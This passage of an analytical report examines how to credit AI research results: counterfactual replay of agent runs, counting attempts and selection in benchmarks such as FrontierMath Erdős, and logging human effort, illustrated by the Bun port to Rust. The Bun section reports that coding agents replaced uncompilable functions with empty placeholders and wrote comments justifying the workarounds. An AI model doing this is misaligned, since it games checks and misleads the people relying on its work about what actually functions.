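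Removing a part also shortens the prompt, which can help or hurt by itself. Li and colleagues therefore calculate each value twice, once with the part deleted and once with neutral filler of the same length in its place. A rule with a high value when replaced by filler but a low value when deleted is a candidate for shortening. The comparison assumes that the filler is neutral, which nobody can guarantee for a language model.

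*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) treats Shapley values as a descriptive summary. It replaces modules in an investment agent with ideal versions to find where performance is lost. A module is a bottleneck if its ideal version recovers the loss, but the result is "unresolved" if nothing is recovered, because a later module may be ignoring its input. The paper tests all eight combinations of three such repairs and reports how much of the gain comes from interactions, alongside the Shapley values. This answers the complaint that Shapley values hide interactions, because readers can see whether two parts that split the credit evenly only work together.

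Another proposal avoids reruns. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a single run to build a graph of which agent's text fed into which, then calculates Shapley-style values from the graph. It proves that these match ordinary Shapley values under certain conditions. But a record of one run can't show what the other agents would have done if one were missing, so the method has to assume their behavior.

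### Changing one decision in a single run

A milestone is often a single run that produced a proof or a finished program, so averages over many tasks don't explain it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that when models read a transcript and try to name the decisive step, their best accuracy on Who&When, a standard benchmark, is only about 14%. Shah instead goes back to a step, lets the same model decide again, continues the run to the end, and repeats this many times. If the outcome often changes, the step mattered.

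Steps interact just as components do. In one of Shah's test cases, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and the published figures imply that each goes wrong 30% of the time. In the recorded run, both did. Holding both steps as recorded makes failure certain. Holding one and redoing the other gives a 30% chance of failure, and redoing both gives 9%, so the Shapley values divide the 91-point difference between the two steps. Each step's value is half of (30 − 9) plus half of (100 − 30), or 45.5 points. Shah's sampling method estimated 44 and 45 points, and about zero for a third, irrelevant step.

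Redoing one step at a time gives a different answer. When the model redoes the first step, it also redoes every later step, so the failure rate falls by 91 points. Redoing only the second lowers it by 70. These effects sum to 161 points, and even an irrelevant early step would seem important because redoing it also redoes the steps that follow. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. So far, Shah has validated the method only on artificial cases with known answers.

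Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested replay on failures of real models in a simulated back office, where an agent handles refunds, recalls and stock. Another model reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action $a'$ at step $t$. The software restores the state before that step and carries out the new action, and then the original agent continues by itself. The score is

$$\hat\rho(t,a') = \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k} Y_j(t,a') \;-\; \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k} Y_j(t,a_t),$$

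where $Y_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, $a_t$ is the agent's original action, and $k$ is 5. The second term is a placebo, which replays the original action in the same way. It is necessary because restarting a failed run can be enough to rescue it. When Canale and Soulis restarted the runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

The experiment tested 13 models on 62 failures. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo (95% interval 40 to 63). None of the 78 differences between pairs of models survived correction for multiple tests, so the ranking means little. The experiment shows that changing one action can often rescue a failed run. In one case, seven of the models rewrote the same email, and the success rate rose from 1 in 5 to 5 in 5. Another model changed a refund one step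 earlier, and the success rate fell from 3 in 5 to zero.

A repair can sometimes succeed at a later action than the original mistake, by undoing the damage. The score for a single failure is also noisy. When one model diagnosed all the failures a second time, its score on a typical failure changed by 21 points, although its average changed by only 3.5.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) uses replay to train coding agents and compares a single pair of continuations at each chosen step. In one example, an agent that read a test file fixed a bug, and a copy that read the documentation instead failed, so training gives the full point of credit to the choice of file. The paper warns that one pair doesn't establish what an action contributed. If both choices led to success half the time, their outcomes would still differ in half of all pairs.

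### Whether the replay matches the original run

Replay assumes that the restored state is the same as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, reviewed existing replay methods and found none that reported a measured rate of agreement with the original run.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp then tested the assumption on 24 saved states in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed procedure chose the actions, so no language model added variation. Five copies restored from each state always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position of the random number generator, so the copies had different tool failures from the original run. Once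 they saved that position, every copy matched the original.

Comparing the copies with each other would have missed the error, and so would comparing final grades, which never changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing an unedited replay with the live run before drawing any conclusions. Canale and Soulis use a similar check, in which their software repeats every recorded action and confirms that each response from the environment is identical before it changes anything. Models that run on a provider's servers can give different answers even at the most deterministic setting, so one continuation is not enough.

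Replay can also isolate the harness's effect on a single decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps a run fixed up to some turn, changes only the context the harness shows the model, and compares samples of the model's next action. In the notation of the agent loop, this changes $C_h$ for one turn. This method takes far fewer tokens than rerunning the task, but it measures only the next action, and a better next action doesn't always lead to a better result.

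The edited context also has to match the state of the environment. If an agent damaged a file, deleting the mistake from its history doesn't repair the file, so the context no longer shows an error that still exists. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment, ChainSWE, that changed the files instead of the context. Coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each started from a correct repository and 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier work.

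### Credit and blame among several models

Some systems combine several models, for example by having them debate an answer or by sending each question to one of them. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, define a model's contribution to such a team as its Shapley value. They estimate it by the drop in the team's score when that model is left out, which takes $n+1$ evaluations for a team of $n$ models instead of $2^n$. They tried 12 ways of combining models on 12 datasets. In 12 of the 15 groups of results, a model's score alone had no significant correlation with its contribution, and in the other three the correlation was at most 0.29.

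Using the leave-one-out drop as the estimate probably weakens the relationship. The exact Shapley value includes the model's solo score with a weight of $1/n$ (one third for a team of three), because the model comes first in that share of the orders. The drop omits the solo score, so two excellent models that can replace each other both get no credit. Feng and colleagues report that the drop follows the exact value closely, but it is safest to read the finding about the relationship as a claim about what a team loses when one member leaves.

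Yang, Mallick and colleagues set out a theory for training such teams in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025). When the team succeeds, each model receives its Shapley value as a reward, and a judge divides that reward among the model's messages. When the team fails, the method penalises the first error and rewards later attempts at repair. To work out what the team would have done without one member, the method replays the recorded run up to that member's first message, then replaces that member with a baseline and has the other models continue from there.

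The rewards are supposed to sum to the team's score, but by the efficiency condition they sum to that score minus what a team made entirely of stand-ins would have achieved. The two totals are equal only if the all-stand-in team scores zero, which is unlikely if the stand-in is a capable model. The theory also depends on the replays being faithful to the original run, and Yang, Mallick and colleagues leave all empirical validation to future work.

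## Counting attempts and selection

Replaying a run can show which decision made it succeed, but not how many other runs failed before someone published that one. A system that solves an open problem on its only attempt is more capable than one that solves it once in two hundred attempts, yet both may produce the same proof. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know how many attempts each system made, including unreported ones. People also choose to report the problems and harness versions on which the system did well.

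In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao criticised the evidence on AI and open problems because "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom quote him in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) and call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator".

### The chance of at least one success

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

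$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

the same formula that gave the odds for random proposals in evolutionary search. At $p = 10\%$, one attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and at least one success turns up in 65% of sets of ten attempts and 99.5% of sets of fifty. Someone who can afford fifty attempts will almost certainly have a success to show, from a system that fails nine times out of ten.

On a benchmark, the share of tasks that a system solves in at least one of $n$ attempts is called pass@n. For $T$ tasks with separate chances $p_i$, its expected value is

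$$\text{pass@}n = \frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^n\bigr].$$

How much repeated attempts raise a score depends on how the passes are spread across tasks, as well as on the average pass rate. Suppose two systems each pass 20% of attempts. One has a 20% chance on every task, so with ten independent attempts per task it solves about 89% of tasks at least once. The other always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, so it stays at 20% however many attempts it gets.

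Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* has a measured case that lies between these two. GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, but 8 across both, so four problems were solved twice and four only once. Had the same six come up each time, the total would have stayed at 6, and with an equal chance on every problem it would have been about 11. (One run used the web app and the other Epoch's own harness, so some of the difference may come from the harness.)

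The same arithmetic applies when the attempts come from different systems. First Proof is a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved without publishing the proofs. In its second round, the organisers ran four AI systems, and 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade, but that doesn't mean any single system solved seven. By contrast, OpenAI ran one internal model on all ten problems for *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), so anyone who grades the proofs knows the score is out of ten.

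A few failed attempts are also weak evidence that a system can't solve a problem. If it fails all $n$ attempts, the 95% upper limit on its chance of success per attempt is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is 63% after three failures and 26% after ten. A system that fails three times in a row might therefore still solve the problem on most attempts.

### Who or what does the selecting

Keeping the best of several attempts can be perfectly legitimate. It depends on whether the deployed system could have made the same choice.

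Some tasks come with an automatic checker that the system can run itself, such as a software test suite or Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. The system can then make a hundred attempts, discard the ones that fail and submit one that passes. In that case its pass@100 measures a real ability, though using that ability takes a hundred attempts.

Users don't have a benchmark's answer key, so if a researcher makes ten attempts at each question and lets the grader pick out the correct answers, the resulting pass@10 is only an upper limit on what a user would get. The user would have ten answers and not know which to believe.

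When people select among a system's outputs, their judgement contributes to the result. An expert who reads ten proposed proofs and recognises the one that works has done something the system could not, and the hours this takes belong in a record of human effort.

Many automatic checkers also make mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts a right answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. The share of accepted answers that are right is

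$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)f}.$$

Suppose a checker accepts $a = 80\%$ of right answers and $f = 5\%$ of wrong ones (invented numbers). If the system succeeds on 10% of attempts, 64% of the accepted answers are right. If it succeeds on 1%, only 14% are. More attempts produce more false positives as well as more successes, so an unreliable checker is least useful on the hardest problems, where few attempts succeed.

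Lean reduces $f$ almost to zero, but only for the statement someone wrote in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean certified only one of them, and human readers are still working through the written one.

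### Sixty-eight open problems and a fixed budget

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark that fixes in advance the number of problems used as the denominator. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of mathematical problems, and Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of them, picked 68 conjectures from those still open in August 2026. He chose them for interest and difficulty, requiring that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean to score on it.

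Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) resolved none.

Even this result needed correcting, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and Epoch's harness metered spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which are about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had actually cost $545–572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and dropped a third success, a disproof that had cost $405. The same runs therefore score 2 at $300 and 3 at roughly $550. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their correction is imperfect because Astra paced its work by a budget tool that overstated how much money was left.

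Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and various agent set-ups, and reported them separately.

| | Benchmark run | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per conjecture | 1 | varied, up to 6 |
| Conjectures resolved | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
| Compute | about $20,000 | over $220,000 |
| Compute per conjecture resolved | about $10,000 | over $44,000 |

Both columns are accurate. The benchmark run measures what Astra does with a known budget, so its result can be compared with other models' results. The full set of attempts is better evidence of what Astra can do at all, but it can't be fairly compared with another model's score of zero in the benchmark run, because nobody spent $220,000 on that model.

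Epoch published how often each of the five fell.

| Problem | Result | Resolved in | Cost of each successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | disproof | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| #74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The table suggests that the benchmark score of 2 was not luck. Astra resolved #74 and #126 every time, always for less than $300, and every success on the other three cost more than $300.

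It also shows how misleading a report of successes alone would be. The cheapest successful attempts at the five problems cost $1,586 in total, less than 1% of what Epoch spent. An announcement that AI had resolved five important open problems for under $1,600 would be true of those five runs but would omit the rest of the spending.

A raw count of attempts can mislead as well. Astra succeeded in 14 of the 20 attempts listed above and failed in all 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures. Its overall success rate was 14 in 192, or 7%, more than double the benchmark's 3%. The rate is higher mainly because ten of the successes are repeated solutions of the same two problems. The 172 attempts also exclude those that infrastructure failures ended before a verdict, which are weak evidence of Astra's ability but still cost money.

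Other people have since solved some of the same problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. It labels whether each solution came from a benchmark run, from Epoch's other attempts or from outside Epoch, with or without AI. Without these labels, a reader could mistake 17 of 68 for a model's score.

### From candidates to new results

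A fixed list of problems is still not enough if it's unclear what counts as solving one. Before Epoch's benchmark, Google DeepMind researchers ran a Gemini-based agent on 700 problems that Bloom's catalogue listed as open. An AI checker discarded the proofs that looked wrong, and human experts graded the rest. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) reports what was left at each stage.

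| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Candidate solutions with a clear grade from experts | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |
| Seemingly new | 5 |

One could report this as a success rate of 0.7% (5 of 700), 1.9% (13 of 700) or 32% (63 of 200). Only the 0.7% rate measures how often the agent found something new on a problem it was given.

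The largest losses came from checking and interpretation. Two thirds of the candidates were wrong even though an AI checker had passed them, as the formula for an unreliable checker predicts when real successes are rare. Another 50 were valid proofs of something other than what Erdős meant, usually because the catalogue's wording allowed a trivial reading. For 8 of the remaining 13, the literature already contained a solution. A problem can stay "open" in a catalogue because nobody has looked for the answer, so this result reflects the problems as much as the agent.

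A formal checker rules out wrong proofs, but people still have to judge whether a proved statement resolves the original problem. Adamczewski and Bloom examine a later run by Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements then available in an open library of Lean conjectures and resolved nine. The nine statements belong to seven problems, because the library splits some problems into parts and includes variants. Bloom judges that four of the seven were unambiguously resolved. A fifth depended on what "density" meant, and two remain open because the agent had settled only some parts or a variant. All nine proofs are correct, but the count falls from nine to four because a statement in Lean isn't always the problem that mathematicians cared about.

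Both runs took their problems from a catalogue without screening them for importance. Bloom has criticised the catalogue as a measure of AI progress because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and were solved with small changes to known techniques. His list of 68 conjectures fixes both the number of problems in the denominator and their difficulty, though the selection reflects one mathematician's taste.

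### The attempts behind 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promises statistics on the number of problems attempted, estimates of the compute used, and summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 results. This was more than it had disclosed in August, when *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* introduced "a selection of ten results".

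Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that the manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The number of manuscripts therefore overstates the number of problems solved. The model had been given roughly 4,000 problems. If each family corresponds to one of those problems, the success rate is about 9%.

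That rate is still provisional. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that three manuscripts had errors, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI corrected others whose mistakes had invalidated their conclusions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports 127 solved problems with Lean code at the release, 3% of the 4,000. According to Infobae, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof in the repository. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the others to be correct or fixable.

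OpenAI did not release a list of the problems its model failed to solve. Sutherland thinks it should. Readers can't tell how much the 9% means without knowing how hard the 4,000 problems were. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were too specific for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of, and suggested that the model had posed them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. A model that writes its own problems could write ones it is likely to solve.

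Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. That statement describes only the successful papers, so it could be true even if several agents received the same prompt. If each problem had one attempt, the chance of success per attempt was about 9%. If each had ten, and all the problems were equally hard, a chance of about 1% per attempt would have produced about as many successes. Sutherland advises treating the single-agent claim as unverified until others can run the model.

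The compute figure may also leave out failed attempts. According to OpenAI's announcement, the average result used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) interprets this as the average per solution found. With 4,000 problems and 372 results, there were about 10 failures for every success. If a failed attempt also took three hours, each result took about 32 hours in total. The true figure could be higher, since an agent may work longest on problems it can't solve, or lower if OpenAI stopped hopeless attempts early.

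OpenAI's most celebrated result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is excluded even from this denominator because the work did not follow the standard procedure. The same is true of a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of objects. A person also edited the zeta paper for readability. We can therefore learn very little from the 9% rate and the three-hour average about how OpenAI got its best result.

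### Selection inside the harness

A harness can make several attempts at a task and select one itself. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that runs an agent five times on each Terminal-Bench 2 task and has a second model choose which result to submit. In one harness, this raised the pass rate from 74.7% to 79.4%.

The second model doesn't see the answer key, so a user with five runs could choose an answer the same way. The 79.4% is therefore a fair score for the whole system, but it is less useful for comparing the underlying model with others, since another model's 74% might come from a single run. Removing only the choosing step lowers the score by 4.7 points.

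Those 4.7 points are about four of the 89 tasks. By the earlier formula, confirming a gain of that size takes roughly 1,400 attempts per version, or a few hundred if comparing the versions on the same tasks removes most of the noise. The gain also requires five runs plus a selection step, so the relevant baseline is another use of the same money, such as one run with five times the budget or a stronger model. If a single long run did equally well, choosing among five runs would have no advantage.

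A benchmark report can hide this kind of selection without containing a false statement. The harness submitted one answer per task, so its developer can say the system made one attempt, although the agent made five.

### Harness versions as attempts

Developers usually score more than one version of a harness. They change a prompt, run the benchmark, change a tool, run it again and publish the version that scores highest. Each version is another attempt at a high score, so the published score is partly luck.

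Suppose a developer has 20 versions that are all equally good, with a true pass rate of 60%, and scores each once on a separate random set of 89 tasks. One score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/89}$, or 5.2 points. The best of $K$ such scores is expected to exceed the true rate by

$$z_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{T}},$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $z_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 versions, $z_K$ is 1.87, so the best one will look about 10 points better than it is. The developer would probably report a pass rate near 70% and believe that the changes had helped.

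In practice, all the versions run on the same tasks, so differences in difficulty cancel out, as they do in a paired ablation, and the inflation is smaller. If half the tasks always pass, 30% always fail and 20% pass half the time, the pass rate is still 60%, but the $p(1-p)$ term in the formula falls from 0.24 to 0.05.

| Equally good versions tried | Inflation, separate tasks | Inflation, shared tasks |
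|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 6.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 9.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 13.0 points | 5.9 points |

Even with shared tasks, the inflation from trying 20 versions is about as large as many published differences between harnesses. The inflation grows slowly after the first few versions, so trying five produces more than half as much as trying 20.

Real versions do differ, so the best score usually reflects some real improvement. If the true pass rates have a standard deviation of $\sigma_v$ and the noise in one score has a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$, the expected share of the winner's lead that is real is

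$$\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

With a true spread of 3 points and the shared-task noise of 2.4, the best of 20 versions would lead the average by about 7 points, of which 4.4 would be real. With the separate-task noise of 5.2 points, the lead would grow to about 11 points, but fewer than 3 would be real.

Counting attempts matters more when harness design is automated, because a search like Meta-Harness can try far more versions than an engineer can. Meta-Harness also chose and scored its harness on the same tasks.

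### Variants tested before a leaderboard entry

Leaderboards normally show only the version that the developer submits. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. If the 27 variants had been equally good, publishing only the highest score would have inflated it by about two standard errors.

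The variants were models rather than harnesses, but the arithmetic is the same for both. An agent benchmark with public tasks is more exposed, because a developer can score any number of harnesses privately without the leaderboard's operators knowing. The operators could ask each team to declare how many versions it had scored. The number would be hard to check, but a team that wanted to hide attempts would have to lie about them instead of just leaving them out.

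### Correcting for the search

The cleanest correction is to score the winner on *held-out tasks*, which played no part in choosing it. Chance can still move that score up or down, but selection no longer inflates it. The drawback is that fewer tasks are left for each step. Splitting 89 tasks into 45 for choosing and 44 for the final test gives the reported score a standard error of up to 7.4 points and makes the choice itself noisier. Held-out tasks also work only once, because a developer who sees a disappointing score, changes the harness and tests again has started selecting on those tasks too.

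Rerunning the winner on the original tasks needs no new tasks and removes the luck of the first run, but the winner may still be overfitted to those tasks. For example, its prompt might happen to mention the right software package for three of them.

Pre-registration means publishing a plan before running the experiment. The plan specifies the harness versions, tasks, number of runs, main statistic and rules for excluding runs. This prevents researchers from choosing among analyses after seeing the results, which is another form of selection. It works only for the choices the plan covers. Starace published his hypotheses about GAIA in advance, but not a rule for server errors, which would have settled which of his two gaps for Opus was the main result.

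Researchers can also report the expected best score for each number of versions tried, as Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Show Your Work* for the tuning of language models. If $K$ versions have scores $s_1 \le s_2 \le \dots \le s_K$, the expected best of $n$ random draws from them (with repeats allowed) is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{K}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{K}\right)^n\right].$$

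The bracket is the chance that $s_i$ is the highest score drawn. Suppose five versions score 50, 55, 60, 62 and 70. The expected best is 59.4 for one draw, 63.2 for two and 67.2 for five. A rival who tried only two versions should compare its best score with 63.2 rather than 70. This makes the comparison fair between teams with large and small budgets, but every score on the curve still includes the luck of selection, so the curve complements held-out tasks but can't replace them.

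### What to count

A reader could reconstruct the denominator of most results if reports gave the number of problems tried, runs, discarded runs and harness versions, along with the total spending. Epoch's full set of attempts and OpenAI's October release show how much a detailed report can still leave out.

| Count | Epoch, all attempts with Astra | OpenAI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 68 conjectures, with a public list | about 4,000, with no list of the failures |
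| Runs | 20 on the five resolved conjectures and 172 on 56 others | one agent for nearly every published paper |
| Discarded runs | left out of the count | no figure in the announcement |
| Harness versions | several agent set-ups | one procedure for most results |
| Total spending | over $220,000 | an average per result only |

Developers should report why they discarded runs as well as how many, because it can be debatable whether the test equipment or the system being tested failed. One example is the GPT-OSS responses that Wang and colleagues' software could not parse. If developers decide which runs to discard after seeing the scores, they will tend to discard failures.

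Runs are the easiest count to get wrong because they have no natural unit. Epoch's agent can hand parts of a problem to sub-agents, so a single attempt may contain several tries at the same lemma. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), which covers a different set of open problems, avoids this ambiguity by specifying four runs per problem, each with a budget of one million output tokens. A problem solved there is a pass@4 result with a known limit on output tokens.

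Total compute spending includes every run, whether the developer used five short runs, one long run or many sub-agents. It also includes crashed runs, abandoned harness versions and attempts at problems that were never solved. A developer who reports only one number should therefore report this total, in tokens as well as dollars because prices change. The total leaves out the contributions of the people around the system.

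## Logging the hours and decisions people contribute

People choose the problem, set up the system and check its answer. To measure this work, someone has to log it, preferably as it happens. Some of it leaves timestamps, and some happens before anyone knows there will be a result.

### What there is to log

The table lists the kinds of work roughly in the order they occur.

| Work | What to record | Timing |
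|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | who proposed it, and what they rejected | mostly recalled |
| Formalising it | who wrote the Lean statement, tests or scoring program | timed as it happens |
| Building the harness | design, tuning and abandoned versions | timed, but shared between results |
| Prompting | the full text of every prompt | messages have timestamps, the thinking before them doesn't |
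| Intervening during runs | what the person changed, and when | messages have timestamps, watching is hard to time |
| Choosing among outputs | who chose, on what grounds, and how many outputs they discarded | timed as it happens |
| Checking | who checked, and what errors they found | timed, but outsiders may continue after publication |
| Writing up | which parts a person wrote or edited | timed as it happens |

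Choosing the problem is the hardest contribution to time. Thomas Bloom was able to pick 68 Erdős conjectures for Epoch AI's benchmark because he had kept a catalogue of such problems for years. A log could record the days he spent on the list, but there is no sensible way to add a share of the years he spent on the catalogue.

Timing is also difficult when one person supervises several agents. In a study of software developers, METR (2026) found that people often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, so they struggled to report how long a task took. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. If a researcher watches four agents for an hour and logs an hour for each, the log shows four hours of human work instead of one. It is safer to log the person's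 day and then divide it among the runs.

Agents also change which kind of work takes the most time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In a made-up example, a job takes 30 hours of writing and 10 of review. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the total falls from 40 hours to 13, 10 of them review. A log that covers only prompting would miss most of the work people still do.

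### Hours per result

A harness can serve many results, so its building hours have to be spread over them. If people spend $B$ hours building a harness that serves $N$ results, and $e_j$ hours on result $j$ itself, the hours for that result are

$$h_j = \frac{B}{N} + e_j.$$

Suppose a team logs 600 hours of building, plus 12 hours for each result: 1 choosing the problem, 2 formalising it, 0.5 prompting, 1.5 intervening, 1 choosing among outputs, 4 checking and 2 writing up.

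| Results from the harness | Building hours per result | Other hours per result | Total per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 12 | 612 |
| 10 | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| 100 | 6 | 12 | 18 |

The same log therefore gives 612 hours if there is one result and 18 hours per result if there are a hundred. The figure for the first result also falls as later results arrive, although the work already done hasn't changed. A team can avoid this problem by publishing $B$, $N$ and $e_j$ separately, so that readers can calculate the figure they need. A rival starting from nothing would need 612 hours to produce one result, while the team needs only 12 more hours for its next one.

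The table assumes that every problem ends in a result. If the team attempts many problems and gets $R$ results, the hours spent on failures should count too:

$$\bar h = \frac{B + \sum_i e_i}{R},$$

where the sum runs over all the problems attempted. Suppose the hundred results came from 1,000 problems, and each failure took 5 hours instead of 12 because there was no output to choose, check or write up. The total is then 600 + 1,200 + 4,500 = 6,300 hours, or 63 per result instead of 18.

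Parts of a harness can also contribute to different numbers of results, so each part's hours should be divided by its own $N$. A guide written for one project contributes to one result, while Claude Code contributes to the results of everyone who uses it. For a team that uses a commercial harness, the vendor's share is close to zero, even though people worked to build the harness.

### The port of Bun to Rust

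Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing it. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he did this in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once on 535,496 lines of Zig, at a cost of about $165,000 at API prices. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the result.)

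Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to map Zig patterns onto Rust, which produced a written porting guide. He read the guide, tried the process on three files and then started it on all 1,448. One Claude wrote each piece of code and two others looked for faults. On most of the 11 days, he monitored these writing and review loops, read their output and had Claude change the instructions when something went wrong. Before merging the new code, he checked that the tests were really running and read a lot of the code alongside the original.

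The three hours are the only time he gives for his own work. If he worked between 8 and 16 hours a day, the total was between 88 and 176 hours. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or roughly 6,000 hours, so the port took between 1/68 and 1/34 of that labour. But the 6,000 hours are his guess, and he adds that the team would never have done the port by hand.

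Commit times can't narrow the range. The agents made 306 commits between 2 and 3 a.m. on 6 May, when Sumner may have been asleep. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives about two days for the translation and about 12 hours for the compiler errors, but those figures also measure the agents' time.

The 11 days also leave out a lot of human work. Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks, written in a language that didn't depend on Zig, so the agents could tell whether the new code behaved like the old. By the formula, the years of work on those tests should be spread over every version of Bun, while the porting guide should count entirely toward this one. A project without such tests would have to write them first and would take much longer than 11 days. Claude Code supplied the software that coordinated the agents, and Sumner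 says he would otherwise have had to write his own harness.

After the merge, the team did 11 rounds of security review with an AI tool and fixed 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before the port but no longer did. Willison (2026) notes that Sumner had been promising a written account since 9 May. It appeared on 8 July.

### What one hint is worth

During the port, the agents began substituting empty placeholders for functions that wouldn't compile and writing long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner added a rule telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He says the behaviour stopped within a few hours. Writing the rule probably took a minute or two, so it counts for less in a log of hours than reading a page of correct code.

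The value of a hint depends on how much it raises the chance of success. If a system succeeds on a fraction $p_0$ of attempts without the hint and $p_1$ with it, the expected number of attempts before a success falls by

$$\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{p_1}.$$

Suppose each attempt costs $100 and a person gives a one-sentence hint that takes ten seconds to type. If the hint raises the success rate from 0.5% to 50%, it saves 198 attempts on average, or $19,800. If it raises the rate from 40% to 50%, it saves an average of half an attempt, or $50.

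One can measure how much a hint helped by running the system repeatedly with and without it, much as Canale and Soulis replayed failed runs with and without a changed action. This is expensive for the most valuable hints. If the system succeeds 0.5% of the time without the hint, it takes about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one success, and those would cost $60,000. It is cheaper to publish every message that people sent during the run, so that experts can judge which ones gave the solution away.

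The problem statement can also contain a hint. Asking a system to prove a conjecture reveals that the conjecture is true, which may be the hardest thing to find out. Epoch's benchmark avoids this by accepting either a proof or a disproof.

### The enzyme discovery and the Copenhagen group

Information can also reach a model before the project log begins. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* credited Claude with the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted into a gene-editing tool.

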